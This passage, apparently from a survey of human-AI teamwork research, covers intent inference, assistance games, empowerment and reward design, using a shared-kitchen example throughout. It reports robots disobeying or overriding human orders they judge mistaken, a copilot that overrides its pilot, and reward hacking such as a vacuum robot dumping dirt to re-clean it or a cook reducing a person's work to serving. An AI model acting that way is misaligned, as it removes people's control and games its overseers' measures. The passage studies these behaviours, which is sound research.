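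In tests on shared robot arms and on human-robot teams, this method reached goals faster than methods that first predict a goal and then act on it. People also had to give less input, spent less time idle and collided with the robot less often. Giving less input clearly helps someone who struggles with a joystick, but it also means that someone who enjoys steering does less of it.

The word "hindsight" refers to the shortcut of calculating each Q_g as if the robot will know the goal from the next step onwards, as it would when looking back on the whole task. Because the calculation assumes that the robot will learn the answer at the next step anyway, asking a question would lose 2 points for no benefit.

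### Planning for what the partner will learn

A more careful method estimates how much the partner is likely to learn, and when. The first calculation valued waiting at 0, as though the partner would never get another chance to act, but in the soup kitchen it can wait one more step and then decide.

After the first step towards the tomatoes, p is 0.88 and asking is worth 8 points. If the person's next step is also to the right, which has a 79 per cent chance of happening, p rises to 0.98 and acting is worth 9.5. Otherwise p falls back to 0.50 and the partner asks, for 8 points. Watching for one more step is therefore worth about 9.2 points on average, and it beats asking at once if the delay loses less than about 1.2 points.

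To do this for a whole task, the partner plans over belief states. A belief state combines what the partner can see with its probabilities for what it can't. Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference*, build theirs from the positions of the person and the AI, a list of finished sub-tasks, and a probability for each sub-task the person might be pursuing. The reward for an AI action a in belief state b is an average over everything the person might be doing:

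R(b, a) = Σ_g P(g) Σ_h P(h | s, g) · R(s, d, a, h)

Here h is the person's action, s the positions and d the list of finished sub-tasks. The AI looks for the policy with the highest expected total of these rewards. It predicts how P(g) will change as the person moves, so its plan accounts for what it will learn later. There are far too many belief states to solve this exactly, so Lin and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated ones.

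Lin and colleagues tested their method in a maze of 64 squares with nine sub-tasks. Either player could complete any sub-task, and each one earned the team 100 points. Every step subtracted 2 points. The simulated person mostly moved sensibly towards a sub-task, but half the time picked the next sub-task at random. The researchers compared their method with three simpler ones, and varied how much information each method had about the person's intention.

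| How the AI chooses | Knows the true intention | Infers the intention | Has no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans over belief states | 776.1 | 775.2 | 773.4 |
| Takes the single most probable action | 769.0 | 768.5 | 763.4 |
| Treats the likeliest intention as certain | 768.7 | 763.1 | 754.5 |
| Weights each intention by its probability | 769.2 | 764.5 | 754.8 |

Planning over beliefs scored highest throughout, but by a small margin. When it and the next-best method both inferred the intention, it led by 6.7 points, or the penalty for about three steps. More surprisingly, it scored higher with no information about the person than any other method did when given the true intention. Knowing the intention perfectly raised its score by less than 3 points.

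So most of the advantage came from planning well, and very little from inferring the person's plans. That may be peculiar to this maze, where there was usually another sub-task to do and a wrong guess wasted only a few steps. A wrong guess would matter more in a kitchen with one pot. Lin and colleagues also left out people who moved sensibly less than about 60 per cent of the time, because the AI would then effectively be doing all the sub-tasks alone, although the reward does not penalise this.

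### Which questions to ask

Asking about everything is safe but tiresome. Fang and colleagues also built a planner for a drone that asks only the questions whose answers could change its route. An operator might tell it to take medicine to an injured person without saying where the medicine is, and the drone might not know whether it can fly past a fire, a net or smoke.

The drone first uses a language model to work out which object the operator means, and asks if several remain plausible. It then finds the routes it might take and lists the obstacles that each one would have to pass. To choose its questions, it minimises the expected cost of everything it still has to ask:

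V(s) = min_U [ λ₁ + |U| · λ₂ + E[V(s′)] ]

In this formula, s is the information the drone has so far, U is the set of obstacles it asks about next, and |U| is the number of obstacles in that set. The penalty for interrupting the person is λ₁, plus λ₂ for each obstacle in the question. The information the drone has after the answers is s′. Once only one route fits the drone's information, V is zero and the drone stops asking.

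Fang and colleagues set λ₁ to 10 and λ₂ to 1. With these values, asking about two obstacles together carries a penalty of 12. Asking about one carries a penalty of 11, and a second question adds another 11 if the first answer doesn't settle the route. Asking separately is therefore better only if the chance of needing the second question is below one in eleven. In one of their examples, the drone asks about the fire and the smoke together but leaves out the net, because the fire is so likely to block the way that the drone probably won't need to know about the net.

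In simulation, the planner that never asked questions succeeded in 71 per cent of simple cases and 40 per cent of complex ones. The selective planner and the one that asked about everything both succeeded every time. In a test with a real drone and three spoken commands, both again succeeded every time, but the selective planner asked an average of 1.3 questions, 51.9 per cent fewer than the exhaustive planner's 2.7. The planner that never asked succeeded with one of the three commands.

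The test used only three commands, and the researchers chose the penalty for an interruption instead of measuring it. Still, the result shows that a partner can skip many questions without losing accuracy if it can identify which facts would change its plan. It is less clear that the method would work for questions about what a person would like to do themselves, since the drone asked only about boxes and obstacles.

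### Showing the person what the AI will do next

The AI partner can also make its behavior easier to understand and let the person adjust to it. This is hard for an AI cook trained by trial and error, because it produces one move at a time and has no plan in words to display.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, worked around this by leaving the AI cook unchanged and training a second model on recordings of the cook playing with a range of partners. During a game of Overcooked-AI, the second model used the last ten steps to predict the cook's next three moves, which appeared on the screen as a trail of arrows.

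Wang and colleagues split 87 participants into three groups. One saw these predictions, one saw random arrows and one saw neither. Everyone played on five floor plans with two AI cooks, one trained with copies of itself and a more cooperative one trained with varied partners. The real predictions raised scores on four of the five floor plans with both cooks. Random arrows didn't help, so the improvement didn't come just from having something extra to look at.

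On the fifth floor plan, most teams settled into an obvious split, with one player filling the pots and the other serving. The players rarely crossed paths, so there was little the arrows could improve.

People who saw the real predictions also said they could better tell what the AI intended. They were no more satisfied with it as a teammate, and they didn't rate the cooperation as significantly more efficient than people who saw no arrows did. Between 60 and 87 per cent of the predicted moves were correct, depending on the cook and the floor plan.

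In one recorded game, the AI cook trained with copies of itself was about to take a route that the person was blocking. The arrows on the display showed this in advance, so the person could get out of the way. The display prevented a collision, but it did so by making it easier for the human to yield.

### Taking over

Some robots go further and stop a person from doing something. In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality*, Natarajan, Xue and Gombolay had 30 people steer a robot across a frozen lake on an eight-by-eight grid, avoiding holes and slippery squares. The person and the robot could both see whether neighbouring squares were slippery, but both made mistakes, and fog hid parts of the map from the person. The score fell by 1 point for each step, 10 for each fall, and 2 each time the person used a sensor that was always right.

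In one study, a robot intervened when it judged its human partner's move to be unsafe or a depart from the shortest route. Depending on the round, it blocked the move or replaced it with its own, with or without an explanation, or it never intervened at all. Teams scored highest on average when the robot replaced the move and explained why, and lowest when it never intervened. Explanations made no statistically significant difference to the scores, but most people preferred the robots that gave them.

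The value of intervening also depends on how the person will react, because a person who disagrees can undo the robot's move and waste several steps. Natarajan and colleagues therefore built a robot that estimates how likely the person is to comply and uses that estimate to plan. The estimate starts out very uncertain, and the robot updates it each time the person accepts or opposes an intervention. In a pilot with six people, this robot scored better than one with fixed rules. However, the researchers limited participants to five uses of the sensor, which forced them to rely on the robot more and may have favored a robot that intervenes.

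### Should the partner obey?

An instruction should carry more weight than a guess about someone's goal, but people sometimes give instructions that don't serve their own ends. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) formalizes the question of when a robot should obey. It gives the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

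In their model, a person orders a robot to take an action, and the robot chooses whether to comply. Both want the same thing, but only the person knows what it is. The person usually gives the best order and sometimes gives a worse one. The robot treats each order as evidence about what the person wants, then takes whichever action is best according to its estimate. Milli and colleagues call the expected gain over simply following orders the autonomy advantage:

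Δ = E[ R(robot's choice) − R(person's order) ]

A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot which makes the best use of its evidence never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does better unless the person's orders are always optimal. The gain comes from combining the evidence of several orders. Suppose a person always prefers the same one of two dishes but names the wrong one 12 per cent of the time. An obedient robot serves the right dish 88 per cent of the time, while a robot that follows the majority of the last three orders does so 96 per cent of the time. The second robot ignores the latest order about one time in ten, and is usually right to do so.

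A robot can eventually gain more by disobeying a less reliable person, but it also takes longer to learn what that person wants. The case for sometimes overriding an instruction is therefore sound, as long as the robot's model of the person is right.

The example depends on the person's taste staying the same. If the person no longer likes tomato soup, the robot will treat their first order for onion soup as a mistake and serve tomato. Milli and colleagues also assume in their model that preferences never change.

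They also tested what happens when the robot's list of things the person might care about is wrong. Extra, irrelevant entries made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but it still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Missing entries made it disobey too often, and it could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many entries rather than too few.

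The reason is that this kind of robot carries out an order only if it is the best choice under some set of preferences the robot can represent. Suppose a person tells the AI cook, "Leave the onions to me." If the cook's model covers only how much soup gets made and how soon, and the cook is faster, no weighting of those two makes this a good order. The cook will treat the order as a human error and take the onions. Its model omits the 12 points that the person attaches to doing the step. The model also scores an action without regard to who chose it, so it can't represent the value of getting one's own way.

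Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to check its model of human preferences. The robot obeys its first ten orders even if it disagrees with them. For each order, it checks whether it would have obeyed had that been the only order it had ever received. With a sound model and their simplest way of estimating preferences, the answer should nearly always be yes. If the answer is often no, the model is missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In simulation, a robot with this check did better than one without it when entries were missing from the model, and just as well when no entries were missing.

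"Should Robots Be Obedient?" recommends, for now, building robots that err on the side of obedience. This advice is easier to follow when people give orders. In a shared kitchen, a person may give none, so the AI partner has to decide whether to treat a hand moving towards the onions as an order.

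## Choosing what the partner should maximise

What an AI cook is built to maximise determines whether it should react when a person reaches for the onions. Researchers have proposed several objectives, and most protect the person's share of the work only under conditions that a designer can easily miss.

### The task score alone

The simplest objective is the task score, which a designer can measure without any theory of what people enjoy. In some jobs, a high score is all the person wants. Someone searching a collapsed building with a robot probably doesn't mind which of them finds the survivors. The score is also hard to fake because it depends on observable events, such as a soup reaching the serving point in a cooking game.

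Training the agent on the score works badly in the one-station kitchen, where a fast AI cook scores highest by keeping the station for itself. It can also fail the person when being considerate would not lower the score. *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a person and an agent who have to get a coin, standing on either side of an obstacle that only the agent can move. The agent can push the obstacle towards the person and take the coin, or pull it back and let the person take it. Both choices earn the same score, so training on the score gives the agent no reason to let the person take the coin.

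People may also care about things the score omits. Gao and colleagues asked 30 experienced players of *Honor of Kings*, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map, what they wanted from a match. A high personal rating got more votes than winning.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that the partner should maximise the person's own reward without knowing at the start what that reward is. Researchers now call this an assistance game. Its objective is the formula for the task score with one added symbol:

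J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the parts of the person's wishes that the designer has allowed to vary, such as which soup they want. The person knows θ, while the partner starts with only a probability for each possible value. Each sees the other's actions, and both receive the same reward. The partner should help satisfy the person's desires without adopting them. For example, a robot that learns that someone wants coffee in the morning should bring them coffee, not want some itself.

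Ordinary inverse planning assumes that people act as if nobody is watching. In an assistance game, the person has a reason to teach their partner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a person and a robot making paperclips and staples. The person goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Working alone, they would make two paperclips. A robot that sees this and assumes they are acting as they would alone learns only that they prefer paperclips. If it started with no idea how strong the preference was, it would estimate the value of a paperclip at 0.75 and make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to the person. If the person instead makes one of each, they give up 0.04 but signal that they value the two about equally. A robot that understands this signal makes 50 of each, worth 50.

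The strongest argument for assistance games is that R depends on both players' actions and on θ, so it can include the 12 points that the person in the earlier example attached to doing a step themselves. A partner that solved this game properly would learn who likes to cook and let them do it. But it can only learn preferences that the designer has included in R and θ, and designers usually include only preferences about the finished product.

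Solving the game is also hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that it reduces to a single planner's problem over belief states, in which the partner needs to remember only the current state and its probabilities for θ. This is exponentially easier than the general problem of two players with private information, but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that it is still too slow to solve during a task. That paper's method finds exact solutions for a class of problems where the partner can resolve all its uncertainty in one step. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) offers fast algorithms for a repeated version of the game, which are guaranteed to approach about 63 per cent of an ideal benchmark if the human follows an algorithm too.

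### AssistanceZero in Minecraft

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In their game, a person and an AI assistant build a house in a simplified version of *Minecraft*, a game about placing and breaking blocks. Only the person sees a transparent blueprint of the house. The pair gains 1 point for each correct action on a block and loses 1 for each incorrect action, whoever takes it.

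A standard trial-and-error method failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. The researchers then rewarded the assistant only for its own correct blocks, but this barely helped. They also warned that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the person from acting so that it could act instead.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the plan from acting on it. A neural network predicts, from everything that has happened so far, which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate many possible continuations and picks the action that leads to the best ones. The network is then trained on the results. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength in Go and chess. AlphaZero was given the rules and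 aim of its games from the start.

Training took far more games than people could play, so the assistant needed a simulated partner. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and trained a model to imitate them, but the model built only 71 per cent of a house in 20 minutes. Adding planning raised this to 91 per cent, close to real people's 95 per cent. The simulated partner needed 179 actions on blocks when it worked with AssistanceZero, compared with 245 when it worked alone. AssistanceZero built 26 per cent of the house, compared with 3 per cent for an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper.

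Sixteen people then each built a house five times, once for practice and then once in each of four conditions, in random order. They rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Assistant | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Trained to imitate an expert helper | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

In the fourth condition, people built alone and needed significantly more actions than with AssistanceZero. Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. If it had built several wrong blocks and the person broke one or two, it would break the rest.

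This is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful partner for a task with an enormous number of possible goals. It is weaker evidence about the person's share of the work, because the researchers counted every action the person was spared as an improvement. Under this reward, the person keeps building only because the assistant doesn't know the plan. An assistant that guessed better would build more of the house, and one that guessed perfectly would leave the person only the few blocks it needed to see to infer the plan. Participants also didn't choose the design, which came from a collection of houses. Someone who enjoys building might have rated the assistant differently if the house had been their own.

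### Rewarding what the person gains

Gao and colleagues wrote some of the person's wishes directly into the objective. They took the four most popular personal goals from their survey: a high personal rating, more highlights, taking part in more of the action and collecting more resources. They then took an expert-level agent, which other researchers had trained only to win, and retrained it on a sum of two rewards:

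J = E[ G + α · G_H ]

G is the total task reward from now on, G_H is the total reward for the person's own goals, and α is the weight on G_H, set to 2.

Simply adding the two rewards produced an agent that followed a simulated player around for the entire match, and its team won far less often. Good players achieve highlights without help, so an agent that stands nearby is rewarded for them whether or not it did anything useful.

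To fix this, the researchers subtracted what the person would have achieved in any case:

Gain(s, a) = E[ G_H | s, a ] − V₀(s)

V₀(s) is the total that the same person could expect from state s when playing with the original agent. The agent learned only from actions with a positive gain over this baseline. Half of the training matches had no human model, to keep the agent good at winning.

The baseline is what the person makes with a task-only partner, one that maximises only the task score. In the one-station kitchen, the person makes no soups with such a partner, so making four counts as a gain of four. A person alone there makes six, so against that baseline they could never gain from sharing the station. The lower baseline gives the partner something to learn from, but it also rewards the partner for giving back part of what a task-only partner would have taken.

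Gao and colleagues tested the retrained agent with 15 players from the top 1 per cent and 15 from the top 30 per cent. In each match, one person played on a team with four agents.

| Players and agent | Matches won | Personal rating | Highlights | Participation | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, original | 52% | 8.86 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 5.30 |
| Top 1%, retrained | 46.7% | 10.28 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 6.28 |
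| Top 30%, original | 34% | 7.44 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 4.98 |
| Top 30%, retrained | 30% | 9.10 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 5.80 |

The weaker group did better on all four personal goals with the retrained agent than the stronger group did with the original. Both groups lost about one more match in every 20 to 25 with the retrained agent, but most participants still preferred it. It sometimes helped by holding back. In one match, the original agent competed with a participant for a monster that yields resources, and the participant missed out. In the same situation, the retrained agent let the participant have it.

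The method is only as good as its list of goals. A player who cares only about winning would be worse off with this partner. For such cases, Gao and colleagues suggest having the agent help with personal goals only while the team's prospects are above a chosen threshold.

A more basic problem is that the reward measures what the person achieves, which may not reflect how much they did. A partner could wear down every opponent and leave the last blow to the person, which would raise the person's rating even as they did less of the fighting.

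### Empowerment

Assistance games and human gain both need some account of what the person wants. Empowerment is a measure of how much a person's actions can influence what happens next, and a partner can try to increase it without knowing their goal at all. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define it as:

Empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′ | s) = max [ H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s) ]

A is a sequence of the person's next actions and S′ is the state they lead to. H measures uncertainty, so I, the mutual information, is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the resulting state. The maximum runs over all the ways the person might choose their actions. If the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. A cook who can get to eight places in the next few steps has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If the AI cook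 blocks a doorway and leaves the person only two reachable places, the person has 1 bit.

Du and colleagues multiplied this quantity by a weight c and added it to the ordinary reward. In their first test, a simulated person stood in the centre of a grid, surrounded by blocks that only a robot could move. The person was trying to reach a particular square, but the robot didn't know which one.

| How the robot chooses | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
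|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

A robot that inferred the wrong goal sometimes put a block on the right one. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the robot no new evidence about the goal, so both stayed stuck. A robot that maximises empowerment avoids this version of the missing-plate problem because it has no list of goals to get wrong. But the person took about twice as many steps with it as with a robot that had a short, correct list, because the empowerment robot opened routes the person didn't need.

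Calculating empowerment exactly is too slow for real-time control, so for a test with people, Du and colleagues estimated it by simulating ten random sequences of actions from each state and measuring how widely the end points spread. Twenty people played *Lunar Lander*, a difficult game about landing a spacecraft with three thrusters, with a software copilot that could change their commands. They landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with one that had the empowerment bonus. The second copilot kept the craft slow and steady, which made it easier to steer to the landing site, but some participants said it left them less control over the side thrusters.

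When Du and colleagues set the weight c too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. A hovering craft has many more possible futures than a landed one, so a reward meant to preserve the pilot's control kept the pilot from landing, which was all the pilot wanted to do.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use a version called effective empowerment:

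E[ Σₜ γᵗ · I(hₜ; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

Here hₜ is the person's action and s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later. The formula measures the influence of what the person actually does, rather than everything they could do, so it doesn't take a maximum over possible actions. This suits a kitchen better, because a cook doesn't need to be able to put onions in every corner. It is also easier to estimate, because a neural network can learn it from recorded play.

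Myers and colleagues paired their partner with a simulated person in Overcooked-AI and compared its scores with three alternatives.

| Floor plan | Effective empowerment | Infers the person's reward | Method of Du and colleagues | Acts at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

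It scored highest on all three floor plans, but the comparison was weak because neither of the other methods reliably beat a partner that moved at random. The scores are less informative than one moment of play, when a pot at the top of the kitchen was nearly full but the partner waited for the simulated person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one there. It gave up a quicker soup to follow the person's lead. No real people took part, so we don't know whether a human cook would have found this helpful or frustrating.

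The paper also proves that high empowerment guarantees a minimum level of average reward if people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states and a person can eventually reach every state. The first condition is hard to accept for a kitchen, where most arrangements of food are useless to everyone.

Maximising empowerment can also work against a person's goal if that goal closes off other options. Myers and colleagues mention a family deciding whether to have a child, which would leave them fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that counted only options would discourage them from having the child. A designer must also choose whose options to count. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) found that an assistant helping one user can reduce a bystander's influence over their surroundings, so that whatever the bystander does, they end up in the same place.

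### Stopping at the next decision

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies empowerment to programming assistants, which suggest code as a person types. These assistants often guess well for a line or two, then go on to write a function the programmer never intended. The paper's method, Empower, trains a language model to write the obvious part and stop before the next real decision.

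It starts from finished programs. It cuts each one at a random point, and a second language model estimates how predictable the continuation is, token by token (a token is a short piece of text). The training example is the longest continuation that is still predictable enough:

i* = max { i : −log₂ P(next i tokens | text so far) < η }

The threshold η sets how uncertain a continuation can become before the assistant should stop writing. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30. The probability of the whole continuation falls from 0.99 to 0.94, 0.85 and then 0.25. With η at 0.32, that probability must stay above 0.80, so the assistant learns to stop after the third token and leave the fourth to the programmer.

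Eighteen people tried to solve a programming problem with Empower and with an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens per suggestion, without knowing which was which. Fourteen of the 18 said they would rather use Empower. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1 per cent of Empower's suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the untrained assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from Empower.

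The improvement is real, but people still rejected more than nine in ten suggestions. Ellis and colleagues set η to 4 for this study because pilot participants tended to prefer it. At that setting, the assistant learns from continuations with a probability as low as 6 per cent, so it makes many choices that a stricter version would have left to the person. The study used only competitive programming problems, which differ a good deal from everyday software work.

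Predictability is an imperfect sign of what a person wants to decide. A variable's name may be hard to predict but not matter, while a programmer might always include the same safety check and care about it very much. A longer-term difficulty, similar to the one with the Minecraft assistant, is that the better a model predicts what programmers will write, the fewer decisions it marks as uncertain and the later it stops. Ellis and colleagues hid the problem statement from the model that judged predictability. A strong model given that statement might predict the whole solution with little uncertainty.

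### A bonus for the person's soups

A designer who wants people to keep cooking can easily go wrong by rewarding the team when they do, and the one-station kitchen shows how. As before, if the person makes h soups in a 120-second shift, the team makes 12 − h.

Add a bonus of b for each soup the person makes, and the AI partner maximises:

12 − h + b·h = 12 + (b − 1)·h

If b is less than 1, the best value of h is zero, so the person makes no soups. If b is more than 1, the best value is six, so the AI is idle for the whole shift. At exactly 1, all values of h are equally good. Sharing the station is therefore never the single best choice, and raising b from 0.9 to 1.1 takes the person from making no soups to making all six.

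Now let the bonus be 4√h:

12 − h + 4√h

The slope of this expression is −1 + 2/√h, which is zero when h is 4. The person makes four soups in 80 seconds and the AI makes four in the remaining 40.

| Soups by the person | Soups by the AI | Team total | With a bonus of 0.9h | With a bonus of 1.1h | With a bonus of 4√h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | **12.0** | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 11.9 | 12.1 | 15.0 |
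| 2 | 8 | 10 | 11.8 | 12.2 | 15.7 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 11.7 | 12.3 | 15.9 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 11.6 | 12.4 | **16.0** |
| 5 | 2 | 7 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 15.9 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 11.4 | **12.6** | 15.8 |

The curved bonus works because each soup the person makes adds less to it than the one before. The first adds 4 points, the fourth 1.07 and the fifth 0.94. Each of these soups also lowers the team's total by one, so the fifth adds less than it takes away. A straight-line bonus adds the same amount for every soup, so if it outweighs the loss for the first soup, it does so for every other soup too.

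Even with this bonus, a partner that learns by trial and error could settle on any split in which the person makes three to six soups, because the last column of the table is nearly flat over that range. The best split also depends on the AI's speed. If the AI cook becomes twice as fast, each soup the person makes lowers the total by three, and with the same bonus the best split leaves the person one soup. To keep them at four, the designer would have to triple the bonus to 12√h. A fixed quota of four soups would still work after the upgrade and is easier to explain, although the team would give up more soup to meet it.

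### Make-work

The partner may also earn any bonus in ways the designer didn't intend. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

In the kitchen, suppose the bonus counts a soup as the person's if the person serves it. The AI cook does the first nine seconds of work on each soup and leaves the person only the serving, which takes two seconds. They make ten soups this way in 110 seconds, and the AI makes one more by itself. The team serves 11 soups, ten of which count as the person's, so the objective comes to 11 + 4√10, or about 23.6. The honest split was worth only 16, so the AI earns a higher reward by reducing the person's job to serving.

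Counting the person's actions instead of their soups would be worse, because the AI could pass the same onion back and forth across a counter to raise the count. A designer can prevent this by counting only handovers that contribute to a finished soup, but a necessary step can still be trivial. A second station would avoid the problem, because the person then makes six soups without any bonus.

### Why keep the person in the work?

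The right size and shape for a bonus depend on why the person's contribution matters, and there are at least four possible reasons.

The person may want to do the work. That preference belongs in their own reward, so an assistance game can handle it if the designer allows for it. The preference varies between people, so in a cooking task, any single bonus for the human's contribution will give some people more cooking than they want.

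The next two reasons are keeping skills and catching errors. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic argument for both in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can, and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But the work is hardest during a failure, and an operator who no longer does the job by hand is out of practice. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* cites later research that raises similar concerns. More autonomous systems can leave operators less aware of the situation and less able to step in, and some studies link routine, trusting use of AI to weaker judgement when experts work without it.

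How much human work this justifies depends on how bad a failure would be. Suppose the AI cook breaks down in one shift out of 20, and the person has to cook alone. Someone in practice makes six soups in that shift, compared with two for someone out of practice. Staying in practice therefore saves an average of 4/20, or 0.2, soups per shift. Since each soup the person makes reduces the team's total by one, this justifies one practice soup every five shifts, far fewer than four per shift. If a breakdown meant a crashed aircraft instead of four missing soups, far more practice would be worthwhile, though some could take place in a simulator.

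A partner trained on each shift separately wouldn't arrange even the one practice soup, because the benefit comes in a later shift, which its reward doesn't include. To catch an error, the person has to be paying attention when the AI makes it, such as when it puts salt in the pot instead of sugar, and cooking one soup every fifth shift won't ensure that.

The fourth reason is authority over the goal. In principle, a person can keep this without doing any of the work, as an architect does without laying bricks, but people often work out what they want while doing something. A cook who tastes the soup halfway through may decide to make it spicier, and an AI that finishes the soup in ten seconds takes away the chance to decide that. Whether the partner stops at the points where the person might change their mind therefore matters more to this authority than how many soups the person makes.

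### Tool or teammate

Some researchers prefer not to give the AI any objective about sharing work. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is the best-known advocate of the view that AI should remain a tool, highly automated and under firm human control. On this view, the person decides who does what. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* notes that critics also object to the language of collaboration, because it can hide the human labour behind AI systems and credit machines for people's work. Its survey of Microsoft employees found them divided over whether AI should take the initiative or be responsible for outcomes.

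The case for treating AI as a teammate depends on what the system does. An AI cook that moves at every time step affects the person's plans even if people call it a tool, so it has to anticipate those plans and make its own moves predictable. RC Trust's *Tool or Team-Mate?* describes a 2026 paper by Greta Ontrup, Magdalena Wischnewski and eight others, which argues that the dispute over whether AI is a tool or a teammate conflates three questions: what a system can do, how people experience it and what responsibilities it should have. An assistant might do a colleague's work and be treated as part of the team but still be unable to take on a colleague's legal or moral responsibility.

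This separation helps because an AI partner can plan around a person as a good teammate would, while the person keeps the final say, as they would with a tool. But a designer who prefers a tool still has to decide what it does between instructions. For example, the AI cook could stay away from the station until the person offers it. The person can then choose any split in the table, from 12 soups made by the AI to six made by the person, and the designer doesn't have to guess how much they enjoy cooking. However, if their employer pays them by the team's total, they may hand over the station for the whole shift even if they would have liked to cook.

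## Training a partner for people it has never met

A designer who has chosen an objective still has to train a policy that achieves it. Training usually takes millions of time steps, far more than people can play, so the AI needs other teammates. The easiest to obtain are copies of itself. Training with copies is called self-play, and it has produced programs that beat human experts at Go and StarCraft. But in a cooperative game, self-play often produces an agent that scores highly with its copy and badly with a person.

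### How self-play creates private habits

Suppose two cooks meet in a narrow corridor. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass and earn 10 points. Otherwise they collide and earn nothing. An agent training with a copy of itself happens, early on, to keep left slightly more than half the time. Its copy does the same, so keeping left earns slightly more than keeping right, and the agent gradually learns to always keep left. It has never had a reason to look where its partner is going. It now earns 10 points every time it meets its copy, but averages 5 with people who keep left half the time.

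Researchers call these habits conventions, and some are much odder than keeping left. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. The agents learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human teammate would guess. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette et al., 2025) describes how an Overcooked agent might hold on to an onion until its teammate stands in a particular spot and faces a particular way, as a copy of the agent always would.

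Carroll and colleagues saw a simpler case in Asymmetric Advantages, where their self-play agents used only the top pot. An agent waited for the person to deliver a soup from that pot while the person was filling the bottom one.

In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) measured how well such habits transfer to new partners. In their version of Overcooked, two cooks who can't communicate have to make one of three salads, and each cook must supply one of the ingredients. The researchers trained nine separate pairs of agents. The agents always succeeded with the partner they had trained with, but only 19 per cent of the time with other partners. Even agents that had settled on the same salad often failed together, so their habits must have differed in more than the choice of salad.

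### Practising with a copy of human play

Carroll and colleagues tried to solve this problem in 2019 by having the agent practise with a model of a person. They recorded about 16 games between two people on each floor plan and split the recordings in half. They trained a neural network on each half to predict what a person would do in a given situation, a method called behaviour cloning. They then trained the agent with one of these models and tested it with the other, which stood in for an unfamiliar person.

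The models were crude and sometimes repeated one action indefinitely, such as walking into the other cook, so the researchers made them move at random after three time steps in the same place. Even so, an agent trained with one did far better than self-play agents when paired with the stand-in.

Sixty people then each played all five floor plans with one of three agents. One agent had trained by self-play, one with a population of other agents and one with the human model. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two on three floor plans and about the same as the better of them on the remaining two. Its lead was smaller than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this was because people can work around a partner's habits. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agents always carried soup along the same route, even if someone was standing in it, and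 people learned to keep out of the way. A partner's score with people therefore partly reflects how those people adapted to it.

An agent trained this way is limited by the accuracy of its human model. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the models predicted people badly and the agent performed worse. In one of the two positions in Asymmetric Advantages, training went poorly and the agent left most of the hard work to the human model. Yu and colleagues later found that these models reproduced only a narrow range of human play. The models also have to be rebuilt from new recordings for each task.

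### A varied population

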